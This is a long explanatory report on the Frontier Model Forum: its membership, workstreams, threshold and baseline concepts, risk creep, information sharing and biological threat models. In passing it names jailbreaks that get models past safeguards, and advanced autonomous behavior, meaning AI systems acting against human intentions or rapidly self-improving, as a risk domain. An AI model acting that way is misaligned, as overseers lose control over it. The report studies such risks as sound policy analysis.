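# The Frontier Model Forum's threat-model work and which risks count as frontier risks

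## The Frontier Model Forum and how its workstreams work

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit organization that a handful of large AI developers set up and fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024 (both dates are from the Forum's *Publications* list). Its job is to develop good practice for the safety and security of the most advanced AI models, support research on the subject, and help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information about it. It focuses on severe risks, chiefly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

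The Forum publishes issue briefs (short papers on a single question), longer technical reports and occasional research updates, none of which bind its members. These documents matter because each member also publishes its own policy on severe AI risks, and the Forum describes what such a policy should contain, including which dangers it should cover.

### Frameworks and threat models

Such a policy is called a frontier AI framework, or a "frontier AI safety framework" in older documents. Developers began refining the idea in late 2023. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies each promised to publish one. By April 2025, twelve major developers had published frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's introduction to its series of technical reports.

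The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) sets out the order that most frameworks follow. The developer first picks the risks it will track. For each risk, it sets an "enabling capability threshold", the Forum's term for the level of ability at which a model could enable serious harm unless the developer adds protection. The developer then tests its models for signs that they have reached the threshold, and adds safeguards if they have. Frameworks also include provisions on how the company governs this process.

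Choosing a sensible threshold requires a threat model, which is an account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help or act. The method comes from cybersecurity and national security. In the cyber report, the Forum suggests starting from the worst outcomes, perhaps with a historical precedent such as NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017. The analyst then lists the attacker's steps in order, writes down the skills and tools the attacker is assumed to have, and looks for the steps where people usually fail.

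In a hypothetical case, a small group with little training wants to shut down a regional electricity company. It has to choose a target, find a weakness in the company's systems, write code that exploits the weakness, spread through the network unnoticed, and then do the damage. The group can choose a target using ordinary web searches, but it gets stuck on the exploit because nobody has the skill to write one. A model that could write the exploit would remove this obstacle, and the extra ability the group gains is called "uplift". From this case, the developer can work out what to test (whether the model can write working exploits for systems like these), roughly where to set the threshold, and which requests the public version should refuse.

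A threat model can also give reason to worry less. If the hard step is obtaining a physical material, better advice from an AI model may not change the risk much.

### What counts as a frontier model, and who may join

The Forum has changed its definition of a frontier model since its launch. In July 2023 the founders spoke of large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" (Torres, *Tech Titans Forge New Frontier*). Read literally, that excludes every existing model. The current definition, on the Forum's *Our mission* page, is easier to apply. It defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either conventional benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities.

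The Frontier Model Forum counts a developer's newest model as a frontier model if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, even if it falls well short of the current best. The Forum says it deliberately set a generous threshold so that more companies in a position to contribute could do so. The threshold rises as newer models pass the one-year mark. It determines which developers qualify for membership, while the Forum uses separate criteria for which risks belong in a framework.

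A company must meet three conditions to join the Frontier Model Forum. The first is being at the frontier. The second, according to the Forum's *Membership* page in June 2025, is a record on safety. The company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose "both public safety and societal risks", publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, show that it has review processes that may delay or suspend a release, and support safety research, including third-party evaluations. Third, the company must commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and helping to pay for its work for at least three years.

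The safety condition means that a developer that thinks talk of severe AI risk is overblown cannot join the Forum. When the Forum reports an "emerging consensus" among its members, some of that consensus was therefore a condition of entry. It is still informative when members converge on a particular threshold, but this is much weaker evidence of what AI developers in general believe.

### Governance, money and Meta's place

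The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations. It states that it does not lobby, but it does answer official requests for comment (five between September 2024 and March 2026, by its own list), and its executive director, Chris Meserole, has testified to Congress. A board of representatives from the member companies oversees him. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six board members, most of whom hold posts in policy or public affairs. They include Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and OpenAI's head of national security policy.

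Member fees fund the organization. Its operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in fiscal year 2025, and between 55% and 61% of its spending went to programs. If six companies split the $3 million evenly, each would pay $500,000, but the annual report gives no breakdown. An organization with that budget cannot employ many scientists, and the knowledge in its publications comes largely from member firms' staff and invited outsiders.

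Research grants come from a separate $12 million initiative, the AI Safety Fund, which the four founders and several philanthropies started in late 2023. The Meridian Institute managed the fund at first, and the Forum took over when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down.

It is unclear whether Meta is still a member of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's December 2025 annual report listed Meta's director of AI policy and governance as a board member. *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole's testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026, refers to "six member firms" and includes Meta among them. That autumn, the Forum announced a method for rating jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model past its safeguards. The announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, quotes executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft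 and OpenAI, but nobody from Meta.

That is weak evidence that Meta has left. Meta may have had no part in this one project, or may not have supplied a quotation. *Explained*, a news report by Kumari dated 9 November 2026, also omits Meta from its list of members, but it omits Amazon too, whose security vice president appears in the announcement. The Forum's home page is also an unreliable guide to membership, since in August 2026 it named only the four founders. Neither Meta nor the Forum seems to have announced an exit. If the three-year commitment applied to Meta from the day it joined, it runs until May 2027. Meta is most likely still a member, though the Forum last clearly confirmed this in June 2026.

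### The five workstreams

Most of the Frontier Model Forum's work on threat models happens in workstreams, standing programs in which member staff and outside experts focus on one subject. The Forum introduced the first workstreams in an August 2024 progress update, covering biology, cyber, the security of AI systems, and safety evaluations in general. It said it divided the work this way because some open questions belong to a single domain, such as how to measure a system's understanding of synthetic biology protocols. Other questions come up in every domain, such as what a coherent safety framework should contain.

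By June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum had removed the evaluations program from its site menu and added one on frameworks. The frameworks program probably absorbed the evaluations program, because the annual report credits the frameworks workstream with the 2024 evaluation briefs. Nuclear risk was the last workstream added, and its page was online by 2 December 2025. That month's annual report still listed four workstreams, but the site menu showed five by June 2026.

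| Workstream | Earliest public trace | First publication in its field |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Bio | August 2024 | Taxonomy of AI-bio safety evaluations, December 2024 |
| AI-Cyber | August 2024 | *AI for Cyber Defense*, November 2024 |
| AI Security | August 2024 | *Foundational Security Practices*, July 2024 |
| Frontier AI Frameworks | June 2025 | *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, July 2024 |
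| AI-Nuclear | December 2025 | *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, January 2026 |

The workstreams' output has been uneven. Of the 18 issue briefs the Forum had released by the end of July 2026, five deal specifically with biology, while the nuclear workstream has published a single research update. The first cyber publication covered defenders, and the full treatment of attackers came fifteen months later. The Forum has no workstream on autonomous AI behavior, though it lists this among the capabilities that worry its members.

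### From a closed meeting to a published brief

The AI-Bio workstream has the fullest public record of how the process runs. It starts with meetings between biosafety and biosecurity specialists from the member companies and outside scientists. The scientists' fields range from virology and microbiology to bioengineering and pandemic preparedness, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page. During the period covered by the annual report, the group met every two months to discuss threat models, evaluations, thresholds and safeguards. Those meetings led to three issue briefs.

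The next step is a draft that records where the participants agree. The Frontier Model Forum described its December 2024 taxonomy as an attempt to "build a preliminary consensus" from the input of member-firm and external experts, and its July 2026 brief on AI agents and biological tools drew on the same mix of people. A text written this way leaves out disagreement, so readers of the brief cannot tell whether a company argued for a stricter threshold and lost.

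The draft then has to pass a review for information hazards, the risks that come from publishing true information, such as a detail that would help someone make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) also warns of attention hazards, where merely raising awareness of how AI could help create a biological threat may increase the danger. The Forum promises on its AI-Bio page to publish only after "careful review and deliberation by domain experts", and its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page makes nearly the same promise. Neither page names the reviewers or explains what would make a draft fail.

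In its reporting-tiers brief, the Forum sorts information from biological safety evaluations into what the public may see, what only trusted expert networks should get, and what should stay private. Two projects supported by the AI Safety Fund illustrate this. The research group SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. The public knows that the test exists and roughly how it works, while the dataset is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers in the field. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, and in December 2025 the dataset and the research papers about it were still waiting for an information-hazard review.

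Secrecy can shape what a threat model covers, as the Forum's nuclear work shows. During 2025 the Forum ran a series of workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research and training body. According to the Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, the experts said at the start that they could make little progress on weapons without highly classified information. They turned instead to the security of civilian nuclear materials and facilities, which outsiders can discuss. In January 2026 the Forum published what it calls a "high-level summary" of initial findings.

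VCDNP (2025) published its own paper from a workshop series that the Forum funded, noting that the findings are those of the authors. Readers can therefore compare two accounts of the workshops, which they cannot do for the biology meetings, though the check is limited because the Forum paid for the workshops. According to VCDNP's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2025), the follow-up half-day meeting and panel in Vienna on 2 December 2025 took place under the Chatham House Rule, so participants could use what they heard but could not attribute it to anyone.

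The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page describes three kinds of information that members signed an agreement to exchange in March 2025: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats to the models themselves, such as attempts to gain unauthorized access; and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Threat models are built from capabilities of this last kind. The Forum has published updates about the arrangement, but the companies keep the exchanges among themselves.

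The Forum sometimes takes public comments on work it has already published. For example, it invited comments on the jailbreak framework until 21 December 2026 and promised to consider them with its members.

This process limits what outsiders can conclude from the Forum's publications. A threat model may lack detail because the group knew little or because reviewers removed it, and readers can't tell which from the text. A risk that never appears in a brief may have come up at every meeting. Publication dates also don't show when the work took place. The nuclear workshops ran during 2025, and the summary appeared on 30 January 2026. If a member had added a nuclear threshold to its framework in between, it would seem from the publication dates alone to have acted before the Forum, though it might have taken the idea from the workshops or brought it to them.

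## How the Forum decides which risks count as frontier risks

The Forum's publications record what its members could agree on, including which risks a frontier AI framework should cover. An early version of that list appears in *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief of 8 November 2024. The Forum told developers to analyze the risks from AI that can develop CBRN weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It said that other domains might emerge, such as increasingly autonomous systems, but that there was no broad consensus yet on what those domains should be.

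The Forum based the brief on the Seoul commitments, expert advice and the few frameworks its members had published by then. As examples, it cited three frameworks from members (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and one from Magic, a developer outside the Forum. The Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published in February 2025, again listed CBRN and advanced cyber risks as the typical subjects of a framework.

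The Forum's list of frontier risks grew on 18 June 2025, when it published the technical report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*. The Forum says there that consensus is emerging on three domains. The third is advanced autonomous behavior, which covers AI systems that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves.

The Forum's wording on autonomy changed from "no broad consensus" to "consensus is emerging" in seven months. By June 2025 all six members had published a framework, which gave the Forum much more material to survey. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also issued second versions, which the Forum cites as examples of developers revising which risks they cover. The new wording may mean that companies had changed their minds about autonomy, or only that more of them had published their views.

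### The four features

Most large developers have broader policies for everyday AI risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, frameworks add scrutiny for dangers that ordinary risk management may not handle well, including dangers from capabilities that no model has yet. An important risk can still belong in the broader policy. The Forum says frameworks are most useful for risks that share four features.

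Heightened marginal risk means that a model adds danger beyond that of existing tools, such as search engines. It might let a low-skilled group make chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could make before, or create a new kind of risk.

The Forum sets no precise cutoff for severity and scale, and it notes that developers have not settled on one either. It refers to severe harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. For comparison, it cites the UK National Risk Register, the British government's public assessment of major emergencies, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. The definition used by FEMA, the US emergency agency, gives no numbers and describes extraordinary levels of casualties, damage or disruption.

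A risk is credible only if there is a believable path from the model to extreme harm. The path can be unlikely, because a large enough catastrophe justifies preparing for a small chance of it. The Forum concedes that developers have little evidence for judging credibility. It asks them to allow for realistic progress in AI without becoming too speculative, but offers no test for telling realistic progress from speculation.

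Velocity and irreversibility describe harm that arrives at once or cannot be undone. The Forum says such risks usually give developers too little warning to react in time.

### A market crash and a slow loss of jobs

The Forum mentions a cyberattack that crashes a financial market as one possible starting point for threat modeling. In such an attack, a criminal group might use an AI model to break into the systems that settle share trades and corrupt the records. Traders could then no longer tell who owns what, and prices would collapse.

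This case shows heightened marginal risk only if the group could not have done the same with ordinary hacking tools. There is some evidence that current models do add something. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, written for his June appearance before Congress, Meserole (2026) said that frontier agents can now find previously unknown software vulnerabilities on their own, and that relatively unsophisticated criminals had begun to make and sell AI-generated ransomware. This is only partial support, because breaking into a settlement system is much harder than selling ransomware.

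On severity, a lasting crash would easily do tens of billions of dollars of damage, though one that reversed by the end of the day might not, since a brief fall in share prices need not mean lost output. The case is credible because attackers have broken into well-defended systems before, even if they have never caused a crash of this kind, and the Forum accepts unlikely paths. Velocity is the easiest feature to show because prices can fall within minutes. Repairing the records would not bring back firms that had gone bankrupt in the meantime.

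Suppose that over ten years employers replace a million office workers with AI systems, and each worker loses $50,000 a year in pay. By the end, the workers lose a total of $50 billion a year, well within the Forum's range for severe economic damage. (A critic could object that the Forum is concerned with public safety and security, or that cheaper services would offset part of the loss.) The systems pose a marginal risk if older software could not have done these jobs. The path to harm is also easy to describe, since employers only have to buy the systems and cut staff.

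Gradual job loss doesn't meet the velocity criterion. It would show up in employment figures for years, giving governments time to respond with retraining, benefits or taxes. A developer doesn't need to hold back a model to prevent a harm that others can see coming and correct as it happens.

The exclusion of job losses is uncertain because the Forum's definition covers impacts that are instantaneous *or* potentially irreversible. Read literally, it would include a slow but permanent harm, and some of the lost occupations might never return. Job losses are excluded only if the analyst gives more weight to the Forum's comment about warning signs. The Forum does not say whether a risk must have all four features or how to weigh them, and it gives no example of a risk that it tested and rejected, so outsiders cannot tell which reading it would apply.

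The Forum also argues for a short list on the grounds that governments in different jurisdictions generally acknowledge these risks and that international laws and norms already apply to some of them, whereas cultural factors may shape how people see other AI risks. It thinks this agreement makes the listed risks well suited to safety engineering methods, such as technical assessments and predefined thresholds. This argument would also count against including job loss, since countries disagree about how much to protect existing jobs. It works well for biological weapons and cyberattacks but is harder to apply to autonomous behavior, which the Forum itself describes as entirely novel and without established methods of assessment.

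### Two kinds of threshold

When a danger is on the list, developers know to watch for it, but they also need a threshold that defines when to act. The Frontier Model Forum compared several ways to set these thresholds in its February 2025 brief.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. It is easy to measure, but it can miss a small model with dangerous abilities and flag a large one that has none. A risk threshold limits the estimated likelihood and size of the harm. Aviation regulators, for example, cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have long records of how aircraft fail, and AI developers have no comparable records. A capability threshold names an ability that would be dangerous without safeguards. An outcome-based threshold, the approach Meta chose, depends on whether the model could uniquely enable a scenario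 that leads to an intolerable result.

Most developers chose capability thresholds. The Forum explains that capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to danger than computation is. The weakness of these thresholds is that the same capability can do more or less harm depending on who can use it and how.

The Frontier Model Forum describes two thresholds that developers apply in sequence. One is the enabling capability threshold, which applies to the model before the developer adds safeguards. Meta's example for a biological scenario is "PhD level proficiency in biology". When a model reaches this threshold, the developer has to examine it more closely and probably add safeguards, though harm will not necessarily follow.

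The Forum's other threshold, the acceptable training or deployment threshold, applies to the model with its safeguards in place. The developer can release the model or continue training it if the remaining risk is low enough, and otherwise restricts it.

A small group might want to shut down a regional electricity company but be unable to write the exploit it needs. A model that can write working exploits for an electricity company's systems crosses the enabling capability threshold. The developer then trains the model to refuse these requests, watches accounts for signs of misuse, and protects the model from theft. These safeguards leave the model's abilities unchanged, so testers try to get the exploits out of it anyway. If they reliably succeed, the model has not met the acceptable deployment threshold.

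Whether a risk counts can depend on how the model is released. Meta rates a model's risk as moderate, high or critical, and takes into account whether it plans a closed service, a limited release or open weights, which anyone can download. Refusals and monitoring protect a closed service much better than a downloaded model, because people who download a model can try to remove its refusals and run it where the developer cannot see them.

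The "if-then" structure spares developers from building safeguards against abilities that no model has yet, but commits them in advance to adding those safeguards when the abilities appear. The commitment is only as firm as the second step, which companies describe in general terms. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. The Forum says such decisions combine test results, the expected strength of the safeguards and society's resilience, so two careful companies could disagree about the same model.

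### Baselines and risk creep

To decide how much risk is acceptable, a developer also has to choose a baseline to compare its model with. The Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds.

Under a static baseline, the developer measures risk against the state of the world at a fixed date, such as 2023. This keeps the standard clear and prevents it from slipping. But the developer may have to hold back a model when competitors have already released similar ones with weaker protection, and the Forum doubts that companies could keep this up without industry-wide or international standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, if laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, a biology model may pose a greater danger than it would have in 2023.

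Under a marginal baseline, a developer assesses how much risk its model adds to what is already possible. This avoids blaming a company for risks that others created. But the baseline shifts with each new release, so the total risk can grow a great deal even if each developer adds only a little. The Forum calls this "risk creep".

As a simplified example, suppose the danger from AI-assisted cyberattacks was 100 in 2023, and a developer must add strong safeguards only if its model raises the danger by more than 10%. Ten models are then released in turn, each raising the danger by 5% over the previous level. After all ten, the danger is 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163. Under a marginal baseline, no developer has to add the safeguards, because each model adds only 5%. Under a static 2023 baseline, the second model brings the total to just over 110, so its developer and every later one must add them.

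In this example, every company keeps cyberattack on its list of tracked risks. Each developer tests its model, publishes the results, and can truthfully report that the model added little risk. A reader who checked only which domains the frameworks cover would see no change, even though protection against cyberattack had weakened.

Risk creep can also happen in a single jump. The Forum warns that a company might release a risky model without considering the consequences, which shifts the baseline for everyone else. The next company can then argue that its model, with the same ability, adds no new risk.

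In June 2025 Forum members used different baselines when assessing models. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared a model with what was already available, which included open-weights models for Microsoft and other companies' frontier models for Meta. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model, before safeguards. But it could reconsider the safeguards it required if a competitor reached the same capability threshold without equivalent protection. In that case it promised to remain more cautious than the competitor and to push for regulation.

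Google said that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. OpenAI could relax its requirements after a rival had verifiably released a similar system without comparable safeguards, but only if it confirmed that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledged the change publicly, and stayed more protective than its competitors. These conditions do restrain OpenAI, and the duty to tell the public is probably the most useful. But risk could still creep up through a series of small changes that each pass the test of not meaningfully increasing it.

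All six companies thus allowed for a competitor's behavior to affect their safeguards. The Forum suggests a compromise in which developers commit to being at least as strict as the current ecosystem and share enough about their safeguards for others to verify this. That would stop one company from falling behind the rest, but it would not stop all of them from becoming less strict together.

Moving baselines can also affect which risks are on the list, because heightened marginal risk is one of the four features. Once anyone can download a model that is good at cyberattacks, a new model of equal ability adds almost no risk. Applying this feature strictly could therefore mean dropping cyberattacks from frameworks just when the danger was greatest. The Forum discusses moving baselines only in connection with thresholds, and none of its texts suggests that it would drop cyberattacks for this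 reason.

### Where the Forum's own lists disagree

The Forum also describes which risks it covers outside the 2024 brief and the 2025 report. In its mission statement, it says that it focuses primarily on significant risks to public safety and security, "including" CBRN and advanced cyber threats. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from March 2025, describes the scope of the members' information-sharing agreement. The Forum's workstreams are a further guide, since they show which subjects have standing programs.

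| Where the boundary appears | CBRN | Cyber | Autonomous behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components brief, November 2024 | Named | Named | A possible later domain, without broad consensus |
| Information-sharing agreement, March 2025 | Named | Named | "Model autonomy" given as an example of a capability of concern |
| Taxonomy report, June 2025 | Emerging consensus | Emerging consensus | Emerging consensus |
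| Mission statement, copy of June 2026 | Named | Named | Not named |
| Workstreams, June 2026 | Biology and nuclear only | Yes | None |

The lists differ most on autonomy, which the mission statement still omitted a year after the taxonomy report. The mission statement uses the word "including," so the lists don't strictly contradict each other, but someone who read only the mission statement would think the Forum deals just with weapons and hacking.

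Oddly, the announcement of the information-sharing agreement contains two different lists of risks. The Forum names CBRN and advanced cyber threats in the sentence on scope, but later lists CBRN, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy as examples of "capabilities of concern". It had spent the previous year working out the scope with members' experts and lawyers, so it published the November 2024 brief, which said there was no broad consensus on autonomy, during these negotiations.

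The two positions are compatible, because agreeing to exchange information about an ability commits a company to much less than promising to test for it and hold back a model that has it. A company could want to hear what others had found about autonomy and still doubt that it belonged in a framework. But the agreement shows that all the members took autonomy seriously enough to include it in a shared document nearly three months before the Forum reported a consensus.

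Chemical and radiological threats are on every list as part of CBRN, but neither has a workstream. Grouping them with biological and nuclear threats under one heading makes the Forum's coverage look more even than it is.

The Forum's grants cover yet another set of risks. According to its annual report, the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025, in the second round of the AI Safety Fund. The subjects included biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents, and synthetic content, meaning text, images or recordings that AI has generated. Synthetic content is not a domain on any of the five lists, but researchers can study a problem that no framework covers.

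The Forum's publications since the taxonomy report differ in which risks they name. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, opens with biological and cyber misuse and "systemic concerns around autonomous action and loss of control". The title of a July 2026 brief on testing models in several languages mentions only CBRN and advanced cyber risks. The Forum seems to address CBRN and cyber risks routinely and to mention autonomy when the context calls for it.

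### Why the information-sharing agreement is narrow

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum calls the scope of the agreement "deliberately narrow." It reasons that a small, well-defined set of risks brings together the teams at each company who work on those risks to exchange information they can act on. A broader agreement might overwhelm them with reports that have no clear use, and people would then stop taking part. This practical reason is separate from the four features, so a risk might have all four and still be a poor subject for the agreement if no company had a team working on it.

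The Forum applies similar reasoning to incident reporting, which it defines as formally notifying a public authority after something has gone wrong. It recommends precise definitions tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm, because broad ones would produce so many reports that officials could miss the serious ones. Near misses and early warnings would go through voluntary channels instead. The Forum also recommends that organizations with a duty to report help write the definitions. These organizations know best what they can detect, but they also have an interest in keeping the duty narrow.

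Only some of what members have done under the agreement is public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that they had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop biology and cyber guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The update gives model autonomy as an example of what members may share but describes no autonomy findings that they have shared, though they may have done so privately.

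Through the agreement, the Forum can also influence its members in a way outsiders would not notice. The agreement limits how companies may use the information they receive, but it lets them use it to inform their own internal policies and governance frameworks. A company could add a threshold to its framework because of something it learned from a competitor through the Forum, and never mention the source. The Forum plans to try the same kind of exchange with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

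### How much the list could differ from what members already did

The Frontier Model Forum describes its taxonomy report as a survey of common practice. It looked at how its members build their frameworks and reported the overlap as an emerging consensus. The Forum never checks each of the three domains against the four features, although the report presents the features first, which gives the impression that the Forum derived the domains from them. For CBRN and cyber, the Forum explains why the harm could be severe and widespread. For autonomous behavior, it mostly describes what might happen and admits that there are no precedents.

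The evidence for consensus is also weaker than the word suggests. The Forum supports the claim by saying that every member's framework includes risks in "two or more" of the three domains. That could be true even if all six companies tracked CBRN and cyber and none tracked autonomy. Coverage was surely broader than that, or the Forum would have had no reason to add autonomy. Still, at least one company most likely tracked only two domains, because the Forum would probably have said so if all six had covered all three.

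A list made this way can't include a danger that no member tracks, however well it fits the four features. It can also leave out a danger that only one or two members track, such as harmful manipulation. Changes to the list will tend to come late, because a company has to change its framework before the Forum can count the change. The Forum uses its own judgment to decide how much overlap amounts to consensus, and it has published no rule for that.

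This does not make the list arbitrary. Six companies that compete with one another have reasons to avoid burdensome commitments, so when most of them adopt the same one, that is some evidence that it is warranted. Outside experts contributed to the texts, and governments were worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks long before AI developers were. The Forum also says it wrote the 2024 brief partly for firms producing their first framework, and a survey of existing practice is useful to them. The four features also give critics a stated standard to judge the list against. But the list is not independent evidence that members chose the right risks, because it came largely from their choices.

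The Forum responds to the charge that its list is too short by saying that the list can grow. In 2024 it said that more domains might emerge, and in 2025 it said that others might reach "a similar consensus status" and that existing domains might change. It expects developers to look for new dangers by studying how people use released models and by consulting experts in fields beyond the current domains. It recommends using the four features to decide whether a newly identified risk belongs in a framework.

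Autonomous behavior is good evidence for this answer, since it went from a possible future domain to an emerging consensus within a year. But the Forum has not explained how someone would propose a new domain, how many members would have to agree, or how long a decision should take. A danger probably has to enter several members' frameworks before the Forum counts it as a frontier risk. Waiting for that is a reasonable way to avoid speculation when the harm would come slowly, but it is a poor fit for the risks the Forum says it cares about most, which may give little warning.

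Other bodies may eventually help decide which risks are on the list. Meserole told Congress about efforts to turn frontier AI frameworks into formal standards, and cited *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*, a draft from INCITS, an American standards organization for information technology. A formal standard could lead companies that have never joined the Forum to use the same list.

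Three of the Forum's members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are also planning their own organization, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation on 15 September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later cited people familiar with the plan who hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, its planned tasks include setting the benchmarks that decide which models need assessment, writing rules for reporting incidents, and specifying how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. It would be hard to write incident rules without deciding which kinds of harm count, although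 none of these tasks is explicitly about choosing risk domains.

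## The biological threat models

The Forum has published more on biological weapons than on any other danger. Its five biology briefs, published between December 2024 and July 2026, cover how to test a model's biological abilities, how much of the results to publish, when a model needs more protection, what protection is available, and what changes when an AI agent can operate specialized biological software.

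### Sorting the tests

The Frontier Model Forum began its work on biological threats in December 2024 with a taxonomy of the tests that developers and researchers were already running, sorted by method and by the ability tested.

The evaluations used three main methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a developer can run on every new model, so it is good for comparing models. In a red-team exercise, people (usually experts) play the attacker and adapt their approach as the model responds. A controlled study compares people who can use the model with people who have only other resources, such as internet search. Controlled studies measure uplift most directly, but only six of the 18 public evaluations the Forum listed used them, while 12 used benchmarks.

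The abilities fall into four groups: general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the ability to automate parts of biological research or weapons development. The Forum divides hazardous knowledge by stage of attack, from forming an idea to amplifying the social effects afterwards. These stages are the closest thing to a biological threat model that the Forum has published. But the Forum does not describe the attackers or say where they usually fail, so a developer could not work out a threshold from the stages alone.

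Developers run most of these tests before they add safeguards, so the results help show whether a model has reached the enabling capability threshold. Separate "safeguard evaluations" test whether the protected model still gives out hazardous information.

The Forum said its next step would be to map specific threat models onto the taxonomy, which would show where tests were missing.

### Who gets to read a threat model

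None of the four later briefs contains that map, and the public would probably not see it anyway. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum proposed reporting tiers that place fully specified threat models in the middle tier, which is open only to trusted contacts such as government agencies, other AI developers and known researchers. The Forum adds that threat models for the most severe dangers should mostly stay private, even from these contacts.

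The public tier covers the research question, the broad method, the participants' background, the main findings and the study's limitations. The private tier holds specific weaknesses in a model, details of training data, and private test sets. A developer might share a weakness more widely once it has fixed the problem, or after a set time such as 12 months.

How much a developer should publish also depends on the result. If a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, the developer may choose to publish little more than an overall risk level. If the developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts want more openness than usual, because the details are less hazardous and outsiders need to be able to check the claim. This is a sensible way to avoid harm, but it gives outsiders the least information for checking a developer's judgment about the most dangerous models.

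The brief is also one of the few places where the Forum records a disagreement. Many experts wanted developers to publish the techniques they use to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Others did not, and the Forum put these techniques in the middle tier.

### The threshold for novices

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) is the most important of the five briefs for deciding what developers should track. The Forum compared its six members' frameworks and found slight variations on one core threshold, which it calls "non-expert uplift". A model crosses this threshold by "significantly enabling human individuals or groups with limited scientific expertise" to acquire, make or use a biological threat, compared with other available resources.

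Crossing a biological threshold, like crossing other enabling capability thresholds, does not prove that a model is dangerous. The Forum accepts that information alone may not be enough to create a weapon, since an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials.

The least clear word in the threshold is "significantly". Members' own versions use "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum admits that developers have to judge how much help that is. Members also use different baselines. According to the Forum's appendix, OpenAI's was the oldest, the tools available in 2021. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's, even if both trusted the same test results.

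The members also describe slightly different attackers. Anthropic describes someone with a basic science or engineering background, while Google DeepMind describes a "low-resourced actor", who might have plenty of expertise but little money. The Forum's wording obscures this difference.

The Forum found full consensus only on the importance of low-skilled attackers. Several members also had thresholds for people with doctoral-level training, who might work in a small group or a state program and use a model to develop something new. The Forum says these thresholds may be important but does not propose a shared one.

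For evidence, the Forum asks developers to combine several kinds of test, because one result is unlikely to settle the question. It suggests concentrating on the bottlenecks in creating a biological threat and checking whether a model is much better than other resources at five things:

- generating or judging ideas through expert-level scientific reasoning
- helping to acquire materials and equipment
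- helping with design, including troubleshooting
- helping with release
- carrying out biological research on its own

The Forum says it is still unclear which combination of results would show that a model had crossed the threshold. Developers therefore have a common list of things to test but no agreed way to reach a decision.

### Two benchmarks from the AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund paid for two tests that could supply some of this evidence. One is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, many of them with images. According to the Frontier Model Forum's annual report, the test addresses whether models could help malicious people do dangerous virology work.

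By 2025, frontier models were already outperforming experts on such benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The test is now a routine part of assessing new models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places the new model Beam among the highest scorers on the questions that need no images. Experts scored only 21.1% on those questions, so leading models have probably been well ahead of them for more than a year.

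Beam measures knowledge of laboratory methods and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Its developers say it doesn't measure whether a model could help someone carry out a biological attack from beginning to end.

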